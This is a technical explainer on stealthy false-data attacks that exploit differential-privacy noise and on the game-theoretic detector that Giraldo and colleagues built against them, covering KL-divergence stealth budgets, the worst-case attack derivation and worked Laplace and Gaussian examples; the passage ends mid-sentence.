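# Attacks that hide false data in differential-privacy noise, and defences built as Nash equilibria

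## How privacy noise can hide false data

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. Organisations meet it by adding random noise, either to the data or to the results they compute from it. NIST, the US standards agency, says large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use DP. In March 2025, it finalised guidelines for judging such guarantees.

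Anyone who screens incoming data for errors or fraud must tolerate the random variation that differential privacy adds, so an attacker who knows how this noise behaves can send false values that look like ordinary noise. *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy* (Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues, 2020) sets out this problem, derives the most damaging attack of this kind and presents a detector designed against it. It describes the attack and detector as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Researchers have since studied related attacks on control systems, machine learning spread over many devices and private surveys.

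### Differential privacy and its noise

Suppose a database holds one number between 0 and 1 for each of four people: 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The total is 2.5. Changing one person's number can move the total by at most 1. This maximum is called the sensitivity of the total, written Δ. The noise has to be large enough to blur a change of that size.

The formal definition compares two databases, x and x′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

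Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε is the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. When the second parameter, δ, is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of a person's data as with another. At ε = 0.5, that limit is about 1.65 times. A positive δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit.

There are two standard ways to generate the noise. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number η with density (1/2b)·e^(−|η|/b), which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is b = Δ/ε. This satisfies ε-differential privacy because moving the centre of the peak by Δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε. For the total of 2.5 with ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. The noise is larger than 2 in either direction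 about 37% of the time, and larger than 6 about 5% of the time. Noise of this size is large relative to a total over four people, but it hardly matters for a total over ten thousand, which needs exactly the same amount.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂/ε, which is valid for ε below 1 and δ above zero. For the same total, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7, more than three times the Laplace figure. But the Gaussian mechanism can add less noise when an organisation publishes many numbers at once. If one person can change each of 100 numbers by 1, Laplace noise scales with the sum of the changes, 100, while Gaussian noise scales with Δ₂, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 10. The standard deviation of the noise on each number is then about 283 for Laplace and 97 for Gaussian.

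With either mechanism, halving ε doubles the noise. The privacy guarantee holds even if everybody knows the type of noise and its scale. Honest analysts need this information to work out their margins of error, but an attacker can use it too.

### Anomaly detection as a choice between two hypotheses

A detector of false data receives one or more values and chooses between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis H0, nobody has interfered, and the values follow a clean distribution f0, which includes the privacy noise. Under the alternative H1, somebody has interfered, and the values follow an attack distribution fa. *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (2026) uses the standard definitions of the two possible errors. A false alarm means rejecting H0 when it is true, and a missed detection means failing to reject H0 when H1 is true.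 The detection rate is one minus the rate of missed detections. It is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises an alarm at every reading has a perfect detection rate but no practical value.

If the defender knows f0 and also has a distribution f1 in mind for the attack, there is a best way to decide. The defender computes the log-likelihood ratio

Λ(y) = ln( f1(y) / f0(y) )

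and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold τ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, if f1 really is the attack distribution, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more attacks. When f0 is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and f1 is the same curve with mean 1, the ratio is simply y − ½, and the test amounts to an alarm on large values.

The weak point is f1, the distribution the defender expects the attacker to use. DP noise has an exact, published formula, so a defender who knows what value the noise should be centred on also knows f0. But the attacker chooses fa, which need not match f1.

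A measure of how hard the two distributions are to tell apart is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(fa‖f0) = ∫ fa(y) ln( fa(y) / f0(y) ) dy.

The KL divergence D(fa‖f0) is the average of the log-likelihood ratio when the data really come from fa and the defender has guessed fa correctly. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In general D(fa‖f0) and D(f0‖fa) differ, but *Hypothesis Testing and KL Divergence* (Nowak, 2015) shows that both equal (μ1 − μ0)²/(2σ²) for two normal distributions with means μ0 and μ1 and the same standard deviation σ. A false shift of 1 unit therefore has a divergence of 0.5 when σ is 1, and of only 0.005 when σ is 10. Nowak also shows that if the data come from some third distribution, the test with its threshold at zero will, over a long run, choose whichever of the two models is closer to that distribution in KL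 divergence. A test based on a poor guess f1 can therefore still detect some attacks, but it will tend to miss an attack that is closer to f0 than to f1.

By Stein's lemma, if a detector sees n independent readings and must keep its detection rate above a fixed level, the lowest false-alarm rate it can reach shrinks roughly as e^(−n·D(fa‖f0)), where D is the KL divergence. *Quantum Relative Entropy* (Blue, 2024) gives a short proof of this rate. The detector adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the n readings and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold T, set slightly below n·D(fa‖f0). Under attack, the sum is close to n·D(fa‖f0) by the law of large numbers, so it almost always passes. Any run of readings that passes is at least e^T times as likely under fa as under f0, so the false-alarm rate is at most e^(−T).

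MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* uses the lemma to show that the required sample size is roughly the logarithm of the inverse error rate divided by the divergence. For a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the shift of 1 unit takes about 28 readings to detect with σ = 1 and about 2,760 with σ = 10, so ten times the noise requires a hundred times as many readings. Alternatively, an attacker can keep the original divergence and shift the readings ten times as far.

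*A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) describes the lemma as giving KL divergence its operational meaning, and considers alternatives that may vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. This is closer to the situation of a defender whose opponent can change tactics. *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint* (2024) presents KL divergence as the best exponent for missed detections, but the order of the two distributions can matter. If a defender fixes the false-alarm rate, as most operators would, D(f0‖fa) determines how fast misses fall with more data. Giraldo and colleagues limit D(fa‖f0), which governs false alarms at a fixed detection rate. The two quantities are equal for normal distributions of equal width, but can differ for others.

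They define a stealthy attack more directly, as one whose detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by no more than a small amount ξ, so that an analyst watching the alarms would notice nothing unusual. They then replace this condition with a stealth budget γ, the largest value of D(fa‖f0) that the attacker allows, and cite Stein's lemma to justify the step. That lemma is about long runs of data, so it does not quite justify the step for a single published number, but another standard result, Pinsker's inequality, does. It shows that, for one reading and any detector, the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most √(γ/2), so a budget of 0.005 keeps the gap within five percentage points. Over n independent readings the divergence grows n-fold, so an attack that is almost undetectable in one reading can become easy to detect in a thousand.

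### Games between attacker and defender

The attacker and defender each do best by anticipating the other, so we can describe their interaction with game theory. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a leader–follower (or Stackelberg) game, one player commits first, and the other responds knowing that choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a zero-sum game, it is also called a saddle point.

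Suppose a defender can guard one of two sensors, and an attacker can strike one of them, winning if it is unguarded. A defender who commits in advance to a particular sensor always loses, because the attacker can strike the other. If either side instead chooses by a fair coin toss, the attacker wins half the time, whatever the other side does. The two coin tosses are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and with them it no longer matters who moves first. Giraldo and colleagues note in the slides for their conference talk that in every finite zero-sum game, the least damage the defender can guarantee by moving first (the minimax) equals the most the attacker can guarantee by moving first (the maximin), and both equal the Nash value.

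In the game defined by Giraldo and colleagues, the defender moves first by choosing and disclosing a detector D. The attacker then picks the attack A that maximises a payoff U(A, D) while remaining stealthy. The defender anticipates this and looks for the detector that minimises the attacker's best payoff. This order of moves is cautious because it assumes that the attacker will find out how the detector works. The attacker chooses among infinitely many probability distributions, so the theorem for finite games does not establish whether a saddle point exists, and Giraldo and colleagues give their own proof.

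### How a limit of c becomes 1.1c

The paper opens with a much simpler detector. A central monitor receives a series of readings, such as the number of cars passing along a stretch of street. Under normal conditions, two successive readings never differ by more than some constant c, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever they do. An attacker who can alter the readings can avoid the alarm by raising each one at most c above the one before. After N steps, the false reading is at most c·N above the starting value, or 100 cars if c is 10 cars and N is 10.

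When a privacy mechanism adds noise to every reading, honest readings will sometimes jump by more than c, and the old rule would produce too many false alarms. Giraldo and colleagues suppose that 99% of the noisy differences stay within 1.1c, and that the operator raises the limit to that figure. The attacker can then make each step 11 cars instead of 10, which adds up to 110 cars over ten steps. The monitor, which never gave a false alarm before, also now gives one in about 1% of comparisons, or about 29 a day at one reading every 30 seconds. Operators who see that many harmless alarms will not investigate each one with much urgency, so an attacker can make a few extreme changes that do trigger the alarm, as long as they are rare enough to pass for the usual errors. This monitor only registers whether a jump exceeded the limit, so it treats a jump of 500 cars the same as a jump of 12, whereas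 a likelihood-ratio test would treat them very differently.

The figure of 1.1c is a mild case. If each count has a sensitivity of 1 and the mechanism adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, two independent draws of noise differ by no more than about 12 cars 99% of the time. To hold false alarms to 1% even when honest traffic is changing as fast as it can, the operator would set the limit near 22 cars. The attacker's reach over ten steps is then 220 cars, more than double the reach without privacy. The noise helps the attacker more when it is large relative to the normal movement of the data, and ε does not measure that ratio.

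### Corrupting results and learning secrets

The theory of DP usually assumes an adversary who reads the published results and tries to learn something about a particular person. The (ε, δ) definition of DP limits how far this adversary can succeed. The attacker that Giraldo and colleagues study wants to make the results wrong, not to learn anyone's secrets. DP was not designed to stop this attacker. It limits what an output can reveal but doesn't guarantee that the output is true, so the attack can succeed completely without compromising anyone's privacy.

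People have carried out false-data attacks without using privacy noise. Giraldo and colleagues cite residents who sent false reports to Waze, the navigation app, to make it show a heavy traffic jam in their neighbourhood and route drivers elsewhere. They contrast their problem with earlier work that used differential privacy as a defence, adding noise so that small malicious changes to an input could not alter a model's prediction.

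The meanings of "classifier" and "utility" vary between fields in this literature. In the 2020 paper, the "classifier" is the anomaly detector, which sorts readings into normal and suspicious, and "utility" is the usefulness of the data. The damage is a wrong estimate, such as an inflated average height or a nonexistent traffic jam. The paper measures this damage by the average shift in the reported value, here called the impact. In federated learning, many clients train one shared model by sending updates that they compute on their own data. The classifier is then typically the model itself, and the damage is its lower accuracy. The server may also run a separate detector over the incoming updates. Game theorists use "utility" for a player's payoff, so the attacker's utility goes up as the utility of the data goes down.

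### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's options depend on where they enter the system, and one option is to act before the noise is added. Ünsal and Önen (2022), in *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism*, study an attacker who inserts extra records into a dataset and relies on the noise added afterwards to hide the change. *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms* (2021) also deals with a central server, which collects raw data from users and adds Laplace noise before release. The attacker wants to make the data differ as much as possible from the real data without being detected. An attacker who can only tamper with the records can move the centre of the published distribution, but cannot control the genuine noise that the mechanism adds around it.

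An attacker can also replace the noise. Under local differential privacy, each person or device adds noise before sending anything, so whoever controls the device controls the noise. An attacker who hacks a roadside sensor can make it skip the prescribed random draw and send a number from any distribution they choose. With crowdsourced data, the attacker doesn't need to hack anything, because they may own some of the devices. Giraldo and colleagues assume the worst case, as cryptographers do when they test a system, in which the attacker sees both the true reading and the noisy one. They expect an attacker who knows less to be easier to catch.

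The remaining place for an attacker is between the database and its reader. The server computes the total and adds its noise correctly, but the attacker intercepts the answer, for example by presenting a fake security certificate to the reader's computer. The attacker doesn't have to compromise the database or the reader's machine. They replace the noisy total with another number, drawn from any distribution they choose.

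## A noisy published total: the worst-case attack distribution

In the four-person database, the true total is 2.5. With ε = 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, the server adds Laplace noise of scale b = 2, so the reader should receive a number drawn from a clean distribution f0 centred on 2.5. An attacker between the server and the reader replaces that number with one drawn from an attack distribution fa. Giraldo, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2017) had already described, in *Security vs. privacy*, how differential-privacy noise can mask attacks on data integrity. Their 2020 paper, written with a fourth author, works out which fa does the most harm.

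The attacker wants the reported total to be as high as possible on average, but also wants it to pass for an honest answer. Giraldo and colleagues turn the second aim into a constraint:

maximise ∫ y fa(y) dy, subject to D(fa‖f0) ≤ γ.

The unknown is an entire probability distribution, which can be any whose KL divergence from f0 stays within the stealth budget γ. An attacker who wants a low total solves the mirror image of this problem.

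### Why the constraint uses KL divergence

Under the paper's definition, an attack is stealthy if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by no more than ξ. With that as the constraint, the problem has no finite answer. Suppose the attacker passes on the honest total 99 times out of 100, and otherwise sends one million. The average goes up by about ten thousand, but no detector's alarm rate can rise by more than one percentage point. By sending larger values, the attacker can raise the average without limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making against worst-case distributions, solves this version of the problem when the values have an upper limit. The worst case then involves moving some of the probability to the highest possible value.

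A KL budget rules this out because the divergence grows as the attacker sends values that are less likely under f0. With Laplace noise of scale 2, a total near one million has an honest probability density of around e^(−500,000). Sending it 1% of the time would add about 5,000 to the divergence, far more than any reasonable budget allows.

The other reason for using KL divergence is Stein's lemma, which links it to the error rates of the best possible detector over many readings. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) use this link to define stealth in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*. They call an attack stealthy at level r if no detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed limit can make its false-alarm rate fall faster than e^(−rk) over k readings. They prove that an attack is stealthy at this level only if its divergence per reading is at most r in the long run. The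 definition covers all such detectors, so the attacker needn't know which one the defender uses.

But the reader of the four-person total receives only one number. For one reading, Pinsker's bound limits the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates to √(γ/2). This is 22 percentage points for γ = 0.1, but 100 points for γ = 2, which is no limit. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) uses a different bound, √(1 − e^(−γ)), which gives 93 points for γ = 2, so a budget of 2 guarantees the attacker very little secrecy under either bound. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is tighter up to a divergence of about 1.594, and the other is tighter above that.

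A fixed budget per reading is weaker still if the server publishes repeatedly, because the divergence adds up. For this reason, *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) instead requires the gap between detection and false alarms to stay below a fixed limit at all times.

### Deriving the attack

Giraldo and colleagues solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, which turn constraints into prices. There are two constraints. The divergence must not exceed γ, and the curve fa must enclose an area of 1, as every probability density does. With a price κ on the first and λ on the second, the attacker maximises

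L = ∫ y fa(y) dy − κ [ ∫ fa(y) ln( fa(y)/f0(y) ) dy − γ ] − λ [ ∫ fa(y) dy − 1 ].

To find the best curve, suppose we already have it and change it slightly, from fa to fa + αp, where p is any function and α is a small number. If fa is the best curve, L can't be rising or falling at α = 0, whatever p is. Differentiating with respect to α gives

∫ p(y) [ y − κ ln( fa(y)/f0(y) ) − κ − λ ] dy = 0.

This has to hold for every p, so the expression in square brackets must be zero at every y. Rearranging gives

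ln( fa(y)/f0(y) ) = y/κ − 1 − λ/κ.

Only the first term on the right depends on y. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the area is 1, gives Theorem 3.1 of the paper:

fa(y) = f0(y) e^(y/κ) / ∫ f0(r) e^(r/κ) dr.

The remaining unknown is κ, which the attacker finds by setting D(fa‖f0) equal to γ.

The attacker multiplies the height of the clean distribution at each point by a factor that grows exponentially with the value, so high totals become more likely and low totals less likely. The attack is mild if κ is large, because the factor then barely changes from one value to the next, and strong if κ is small. As γ falls to zero, κ goes to infinity and fa becomes f0. A small increase in the budget raises the average by κ times that increase.

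The exponential form comes from how changes to the distribution use up the attacker's budget. Moving a little probability from a total of 3 to 4 raises the average by the same amount as moving it from 9 to 10. At the best curve, the two moves must also use the same amount of the budget, so the log-likelihood ratio has to rise in equal steps, forming a straight line.

Strictly, this argument shows only that small changes can't improve the curve. A result from the 1970s, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, covers large changes too. As *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states it, the reweighted distribution gives the largest possible value of an average minus a divergence. Here, this means that for every fa,

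(mean of fa)/κ − D(fa‖f0) ≤ ln ∫ f0(r) e^(r/κ) dr,

with equality for the distribution in the theorem. Any attack with a divergence of at most γ therefore has a mean of at most κγ + κ ln ∫ f0(r) e^(r/κ) dr. The attack in the theorem reaches that limit, so nothing within the budget can beat it.

*Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) traces this reweighting to a 1932 work by the Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher, after whom it is called the Esscher transform. In finance, the highest mean within a KL budget is called the Entropic Value-at-Risk, a measure of how bad a loss could be. The 2020 paper's contribution was to recognise that an attacker on a private system faces this problem, and that the privacy mechanism publishes the f0 the attacker needs.

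The theorem is stated for any f0, but it requires the integral in the formula to be finite for some κ. Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions*, note the same restriction on the finance measure. Normal and Laplace noise meet this condition. But for noise whose tails fall off as a power of the distance, such as Student's t, the exponential factor grows faster than the tails shrink, so the integral is infinite for every κ. An attacker could then push the average as high as they liked on any budget above zero.

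### Normal noise

If f0 is a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ, multiplying it by e^(y/κ) gives another normal distribution. The exponent −(y − θ)²/(2σ²) + y/κ is still a quadratic in y with the same leading term, so the width doesn't change. Its peak moves up by σ²/κ. Setting the divergence, which is the squared shift divided by 2σ², equal to γ gives κ = σ/√(2γ) and

shift = √(2γ) · σ.

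The best attack on normal noise is therefore very simple. The attacker adds a constant to the honest answer.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves the same formula in a different way and credits it to Hu and Hong (2013). Its version also applies to several numbers at once. Suppose a server publishes 100 totals with independent noise of equal size, and the attacker wants to inflate their sum. The budget is shared across all the totals, so each one moves by only a tenth of √(2γ)·σ, and the sum moves by ten times √(2γ)·σ.

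### Laplace noise

With Laplace noise of scale b around the true total θ, the reweighted density is

fa(y) = (κ² − b²)/(2bκ²) · e^( −|y − θ|/b + (y − θ)/κ ), for κ > b.

The condition κ > b keeps the exponential factor from growing faster than the Laplace tail shrinks. The multiplier solves

2b²/(κ² − b²) + ln(1 − b²/κ²) = γ,

and the shift is

2b²κ/(κ² − b²).

The attack distribution is no longer a Laplace distribution, because its two sides fall off at different rates. The scale increases to bκ/(κ − b) above the true total θ and decreases to bκ/(κ + b) below it. The attacker shifts the average, but the most likely value is still θ.

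For b = 2 and a budget of γ = 0.1, the equation gives κ ≈ 6.77. As a check, 8/(45.80 − 4) ≈ 0.191 and ln(1 − 4/45.80) ≈ −0.091, which add up to 0.1. To produce the false total, the attacker can first choose at random whether to raise or lower the true total of 2.5, raising it with probability 65%. They then draw the size of the change from an exponential distribution, with mean 2.84 for an increase and 1.54 for a decrease. The average false total is 3.80, which is 1.30 too high.

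For γ = 2, κ falls to about 2.60, close to its lower limit of 2. The false total is above the truth 88% of the time, and when it is, it exceeds the truth by 8.66 on average. The average report is about 10, although four people with values between 0 and 1 can't have a total above 4.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier κ | 6.77 | 2.60 |
| Shift, best attack on Laplace noise | 1.30 | 7.53 |
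| Shift, adding a constant to Laplace noise | 0.97 | 5.90 |
| Shift, normal noise of equal variance | 1.26 | 5.66 |

Giraldo and colleagues find κ numerically. Mishura and colleagues later gave an exact solution for Laplace noise, which provides an independent check. The shift is −bW·√(1 + 2/W), where W is the solution of W·e^W = −2e^(−2−γ) that lies below −1, given by the Lambert function. For b = 2 and γ = 2, W is about −4.895 and the shift is 2 × 4.895 × 0.769, or about 7.53.

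An attacker who simply raises every Laplace answer by a constant can achieve only 0.97 within the smaller budget, as the third row of the table shows. The theorem's reweighted attack achieves about a third more at the same divergence.

The last row uses normal noise with the same standard deviation as the Laplace noise, 2√2 or about 2.83. For the small budget, the two shifts are almost the same, because a mild attack produces a shift close to √(2γ) times the standard deviation, whatever the shape of the noise. With a larger budget, the attacker starts to use the tails. The exponent of the normal density falls with the square of the distance from the centre, so very high totals soon use up much of the budget, while the exponent of the Laplace density falls only in proportion to the distance, which makes honest answers far from the truth more common. At γ = 2, this heavier tail makes the attacker's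 shift 33% larger. When the budget rises from 2 to 8, the shift doubles to 11.3 for normal noise but nearly triples to 21.5 for Laplace noise.

The best test on a single reading is an alarm on high totals, because the log-likelihood ratio rises with y. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms would catch the γ = 0.1 attack about 4% of the time and the γ = 2 attack about 36% of the time. Across all thresholds, the largest possible gap between the detection and false-alarm rates is 15 percentage points for the first attack and 52 for the second, well below the general bounds of 22 and 93. Even so, most operators wouldn't call the second attack stealthy, because its shift of 7.5 carries a considerable risk of being caught.

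### More privacy, more damage

In the equation for κ, the scale b appears only in the ratio b/κ, so the budget γ fixes that ratio. The shift is therefore b multiplied by a number that depends only on γ, about 0.648 for γ = 0.1 and 3.76 for γ = 2. Since b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity, the shift is proportional to 1/ε, and halving ε doubles it at the same risk of detection.

| Privacy loss ε | Noise scale b | Shift, γ = 0.1 | Shift, γ = 2 |
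|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 3.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.30 | 7.53 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.59 | 15.06 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.48 | 37.65 |

Giraldo and colleagues plot this trade-off for ε from 0.1 to 0.9. Their graph shows the average false total, which includes the true value of 2.5, so their curves don't quite double when ε is halved.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the database, so the same attack also adds 7.5 to a total over ten thousand people, where it hardly matters. The attack is most harmful in small groups or at very strict privacy settings, where honest answers are also least useful. Averaging over many releases, however, reduces the honest noise but not the attacker's shift.

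For normal noise, the shift is √(2γ)·σ, so it also doubles when σ doubles. Comparing noise of equal variance shows the effect of the tail, but in practice an operator chooses noise to meet a privacy guarantee. For the same ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.00001, the standard Gaussian mechanism needs a σ of about 9.7. The attacker can then shift the total by 4.3 with the small budget and 19.4 with the large one. The Gaussian mechanism therefore lets the attacker shift a single published total much further than Laplace noise does, despite its lighter tail.

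*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) also shows that σ can't keep shrinking in proportion to 1/ε indefinitely as ε grows. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that noise set this way fails to give the promised privacy when ε is large, and lists many papers that used the rule for large ε anyway. An operator who raises ε to limit the damage from attacks therefore can't assume the formula still holds.

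### Testing the assumptions

The most questionable assumption is that the defender knows f0. The type of noise and its scale are public, but f0 is centred on the true total, which is what the reader is trying to learn. If the reader has no other information, the attacker can add 1.5 to every honest answer, and the results will have the same distribution as an honest server's answers for four people who all have the value 1. No test can tell these two situations apart, even after many readings. The budget γ therefore measures stealth against a defender who can already predict the answer well, for instance from last month's total or a neighbouring sensor. Errors in that prediction widen the clean distribution and let the attacker shift the answer further within the same budget.

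Giraldo and colleagues also let the attacker see the true total, which someone who intercepts the answer wouldn't normally see. The best attack on normal noise adds a constant, so the attacker needs only the intercepted answer and the published σ. For Laplace noise, the two-step recipe starts from the true total of 2.5, but an attacker who doesn't know it can still add a constant and reach 0.97 instead of 1.30, or 5.90 instead of 7.53. Knowing the true total therefore increases the damage by at most about a third in these examples. Giraldo and colleagues expect attackers with less knowledge to be easier to catch, but under normal noise an attacker who lacks only the raw data is no easier to catch.

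The derivation also puts no limit on the reported values. A server that knows the total must lie between 0 and 4 can replace anything lower with 0 and anything higher with 4. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because processing a differentially private result never does. The reader can apply the same limits to whatever arrives. About 24% of honest answers will then be exactly 4. An attacker with a budget of 2 can send 4 every time, because the divergence is only ln(1/0.236), or 1.44. Some of the budget is left over, but the report can't be more than 1.5 above the truth, compared with 7.53 before. The limits reduce accuracy, lowering the average honest answer from 2.5 to about 2.3. They also help much less when there are thousands of people, because the noise rarely takes the total outside its possible range.

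The paper measures damage only by the mean, which suits an attacker who wants to inflate an estimate, but other aims lead to other attacks. The problem in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* allows any measure of damage ℓ(y), and the same derivation then gives fa proportional to f0(y)·e^(ℓ(y)/κ). Suppose an agency acts whenever the reported total is above 3.5. Honest noise triggers this 30% of the time, and the mean-shifting attack with γ = 0.1 raises it to 46%. An attacker who cares only about the trigger can reach 52% with the same γ by making every total above 3.5 about 1.7 times as likely and every total below it about 0.7 times as likely. Totals far above 3.5 help this attacker no more than totals just above it, so the attack raises the probability of both by the same factor.

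If damage is measured as the average of the worst outcomes, the reweighting can have two parts. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) derives this form for an exponential clean distribution, where the exponential factor is steeper above a threshold than below it.

Bai and colleagues measure damage by the squared error of an estimate in a control system. In that setting, the best attack leaves the average unchanged and widens the noise. If we apply their formula to a single reading with normal noise and γ = 0.1, this attack can increase the variance by 77%, whereas the best attack that only shifts the average adds a squared error equal to 20% of the original variance. Widening the noise makes the false values too low as often as too high, so the attack has zero impact when impact is measured as an average shift.

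## The matching detector, and in what sense it is a Nash equilibrium

The exponentially reweighted attack does the most damage within a given KL divergence from the clean distribution f0. Even a defender who knows f0 must guess the attacker's distribution to build the detector. Giraldo and colleagues derive the best guess for a defender who expects the attacker to learn it.

### The game

Take the published total again, with a true value of 2.5 and Laplace noise of scale 2. The defender moves first and announces an assumed attack distribution f1. The detector gives each reported total y a score, the log-likelihood ratio Λ(y) = ln( f1(y)/f0(y) ). The attacker learns f1 and then chooses fa, the real distribution of the false total. To stay hidden, the attacker keeps the average score at or below a limit γ. Within that limit, they want the highest possible mean. The defender's problem is therefore

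min over f1, max over fa, of ∫ y fa(y) dy, subject to ∫ fa(y) ln( f1(y)/f0(y) ) dy ≤ γ.

This limit differs from the stealth budget of the earlier problem, which was a limit on D(fa‖f0). The two are related by

average score = D(fa‖f0) − D(fa‖f1).

The second term is the defender's penalty for guessing wrong. If the guess f1 equals fa, the penalty is zero and the average score is the KL divergence. Any other guess gives the attack a lower average score.

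Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, note that security researchers often make the defender the leader in such games because they expect the attacker to observe the defence and react to it. The usual way to solve a leader–follower game is to find the attacker's best reply to every possible f1, then pick the f1 whose best reply does the least harm. Here that would mean solving a problem over all probability distributions for each of infinitely many f1, but Giraldo and colleagues found a shorter method.

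### Three steps from max-min to min-max

The first step is to reverse the order of moves. The attacker commits to fa, and the defender sees it and sets f1 = fa. This is the defender's best reply because it removes the penalty D(fa‖f1) and so maximizes the average score. The limit on the score then becomes D(fa‖f0) ≤ γ, which gives the attacker's original problem.

The second step is to solve that problem. Its solution is the reweighted distribution, which we can call f⋆:

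f⋆(y) = f0(y) e^(y/κ) / M, where M = ∫ f0(r) e^(r/κ) dr.

With γ = 0.1, the multiplier κ is 6.77 and the average false total is 3.80, or 1.30 above the truth.

The reversed game favours the defender, who moves second and can react to the attacker's choice. Its value of 3.80 is therefore only a lower bound on the damage in the real game, where the defender moves first. The third step is to show that the real game has the same value. In Theorem 4.1, Giraldo and colleagues state that there is a saddle point when the attacker uses f⋆ and the defender assumes f⋆, so neither gains by switching alone.

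### The proof, reworked

The proof has two halves, one for each player. First, suppose the defender commits to f1 = f⋆. The clean distribution cancels out of the ratio, and the score is a straight line:

Λ⋆(y) = y/κ − ln M.

In the example, the score is (y − 2.5)/6.77 − 0.091. This is a straight-line function of y, so its average depends only on the average of y. An attack with mean μ has an average score of (μ − 2.5)/6.77 − 0.091, whatever its shape. If that average can't exceed 0.1, then μ − 2.5 is at most 6.77 × 0.191, which is 1.30. By committing to f⋆, the defender therefore limits the attack's mean to 3.80.

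Now suppose the defender commits to any other f1, and the attacker uses f⋆ regardless. Since D(f⋆‖f0) = γ, the average score is

γ − D(f⋆‖f1),

which is never more than γ because a divergence is never negative. So f⋆ stays within the limit against every detector of this kind, and the attacker can always reach 3.80. The defender can guarantee that the mean is no higher than 3.80 and the attacker can guarantee that it is no lower, so this is the value of the game.

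The order of moves therefore doesn't matter. A defender who publishes the detector in advance suffers no more damage than one who sees the attacker's distribution first, so the design doesn't need to be secret.

The guess does matter, because a natural alternative to f⋆ gives a detector that doesn't limit the damage at all. This alternative is honest noise moved up by a constant, here a Laplace distribution centred on 3.80. Its score rises between 2.5 and 3.80 but is flat outside that range, at −0.65 below and +0.65 above. An attacker who sends 2.5 in 43% of reports and one million in the other 57% has an average score of about 0.09, which is within the limit. They could replace the million with any larger number without raising their score. For normal noise, the problem doesn't arise, because moving the distribution up by a constant gives f⋆ itself.

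The defender can also choose the right family of distributions but prepare for the wrong budget γ. If they build the detector for γ = 2 and the attacker keeps the average score below 0.1, the shift can reach 2.59, twice the equilibrium value. If they build it for γ = 0.1 and the attacker's limit is 2, the shift can reach 14.2 instead of 7.53. The equilibrium assumes that both sides use the same γ, but a real defender doesn't know how much risk an attacker will accept.

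f⋆ is the only guess that holds the attacker to 3.80. The score for such a guess must lie on or above some straight line through the point where y = 3.80 and the score is 0.1. Otherwise the attacker could mix low and high values to raise the mean without exceeding the limit. Among densities with a total area of 1, only f⋆ meets the straight-line condition.

### What the score limit means

The limit on the average score corresponds to an alarm threshold over a long run of n independent reports. If the defender adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds nγ, the false-alarm rate is at most e^(−nγ) for every choice of f1, by the same argument that gave the bound in Stein's lemma. With γ = 0.1 and 100 reports, that bound is about one in 22,000. By the law of large numbers, if the run is long enough, an attack will almost certainly stay under the threshold if its average score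 is below γ and cross it if its average score is above γ. The game therefore compares detectors with the same false-alarm guarantee by how far an attacker can shift the mean indefinitely without being caught.

When f1 = f⋆, each score is a linear function of the reported total, so adding up the scores is equivalent to adding up the totals. The matching detector for a long run therefore checks whether the average report is too high.

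### What a Nash equilibrium means here

In an ordinary zero-sum game, both players' choices affect a single payoff. Giraldo and colleagues first define the payoff as the probability that the detector raises no alarm, but in the problem they solve, it is the mean of the false total. The mean doesn't depend on the detector. The defender's choice of f1 affects only which attacks the attacker may use.

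This makes one half of the saddle-point condition almost trivial. Against an attacker committed to f⋆, every f1 gives the same mean of 3.80. The defender could even set f1 = f0, which gives every report a score of zero and never raises an alarm, without doing worse by this measure. Giraldo and colleagues justify this half by citing the optimality of the likelihood-ratio test, but that result is about error rates, which are not part of the payoff. The defender chooses f⋆ because any other guess would give the attacker a reason to switch.

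We can turn this into an ordinary game by charging the attacker for the score instead of limiting it. Let the payoff be

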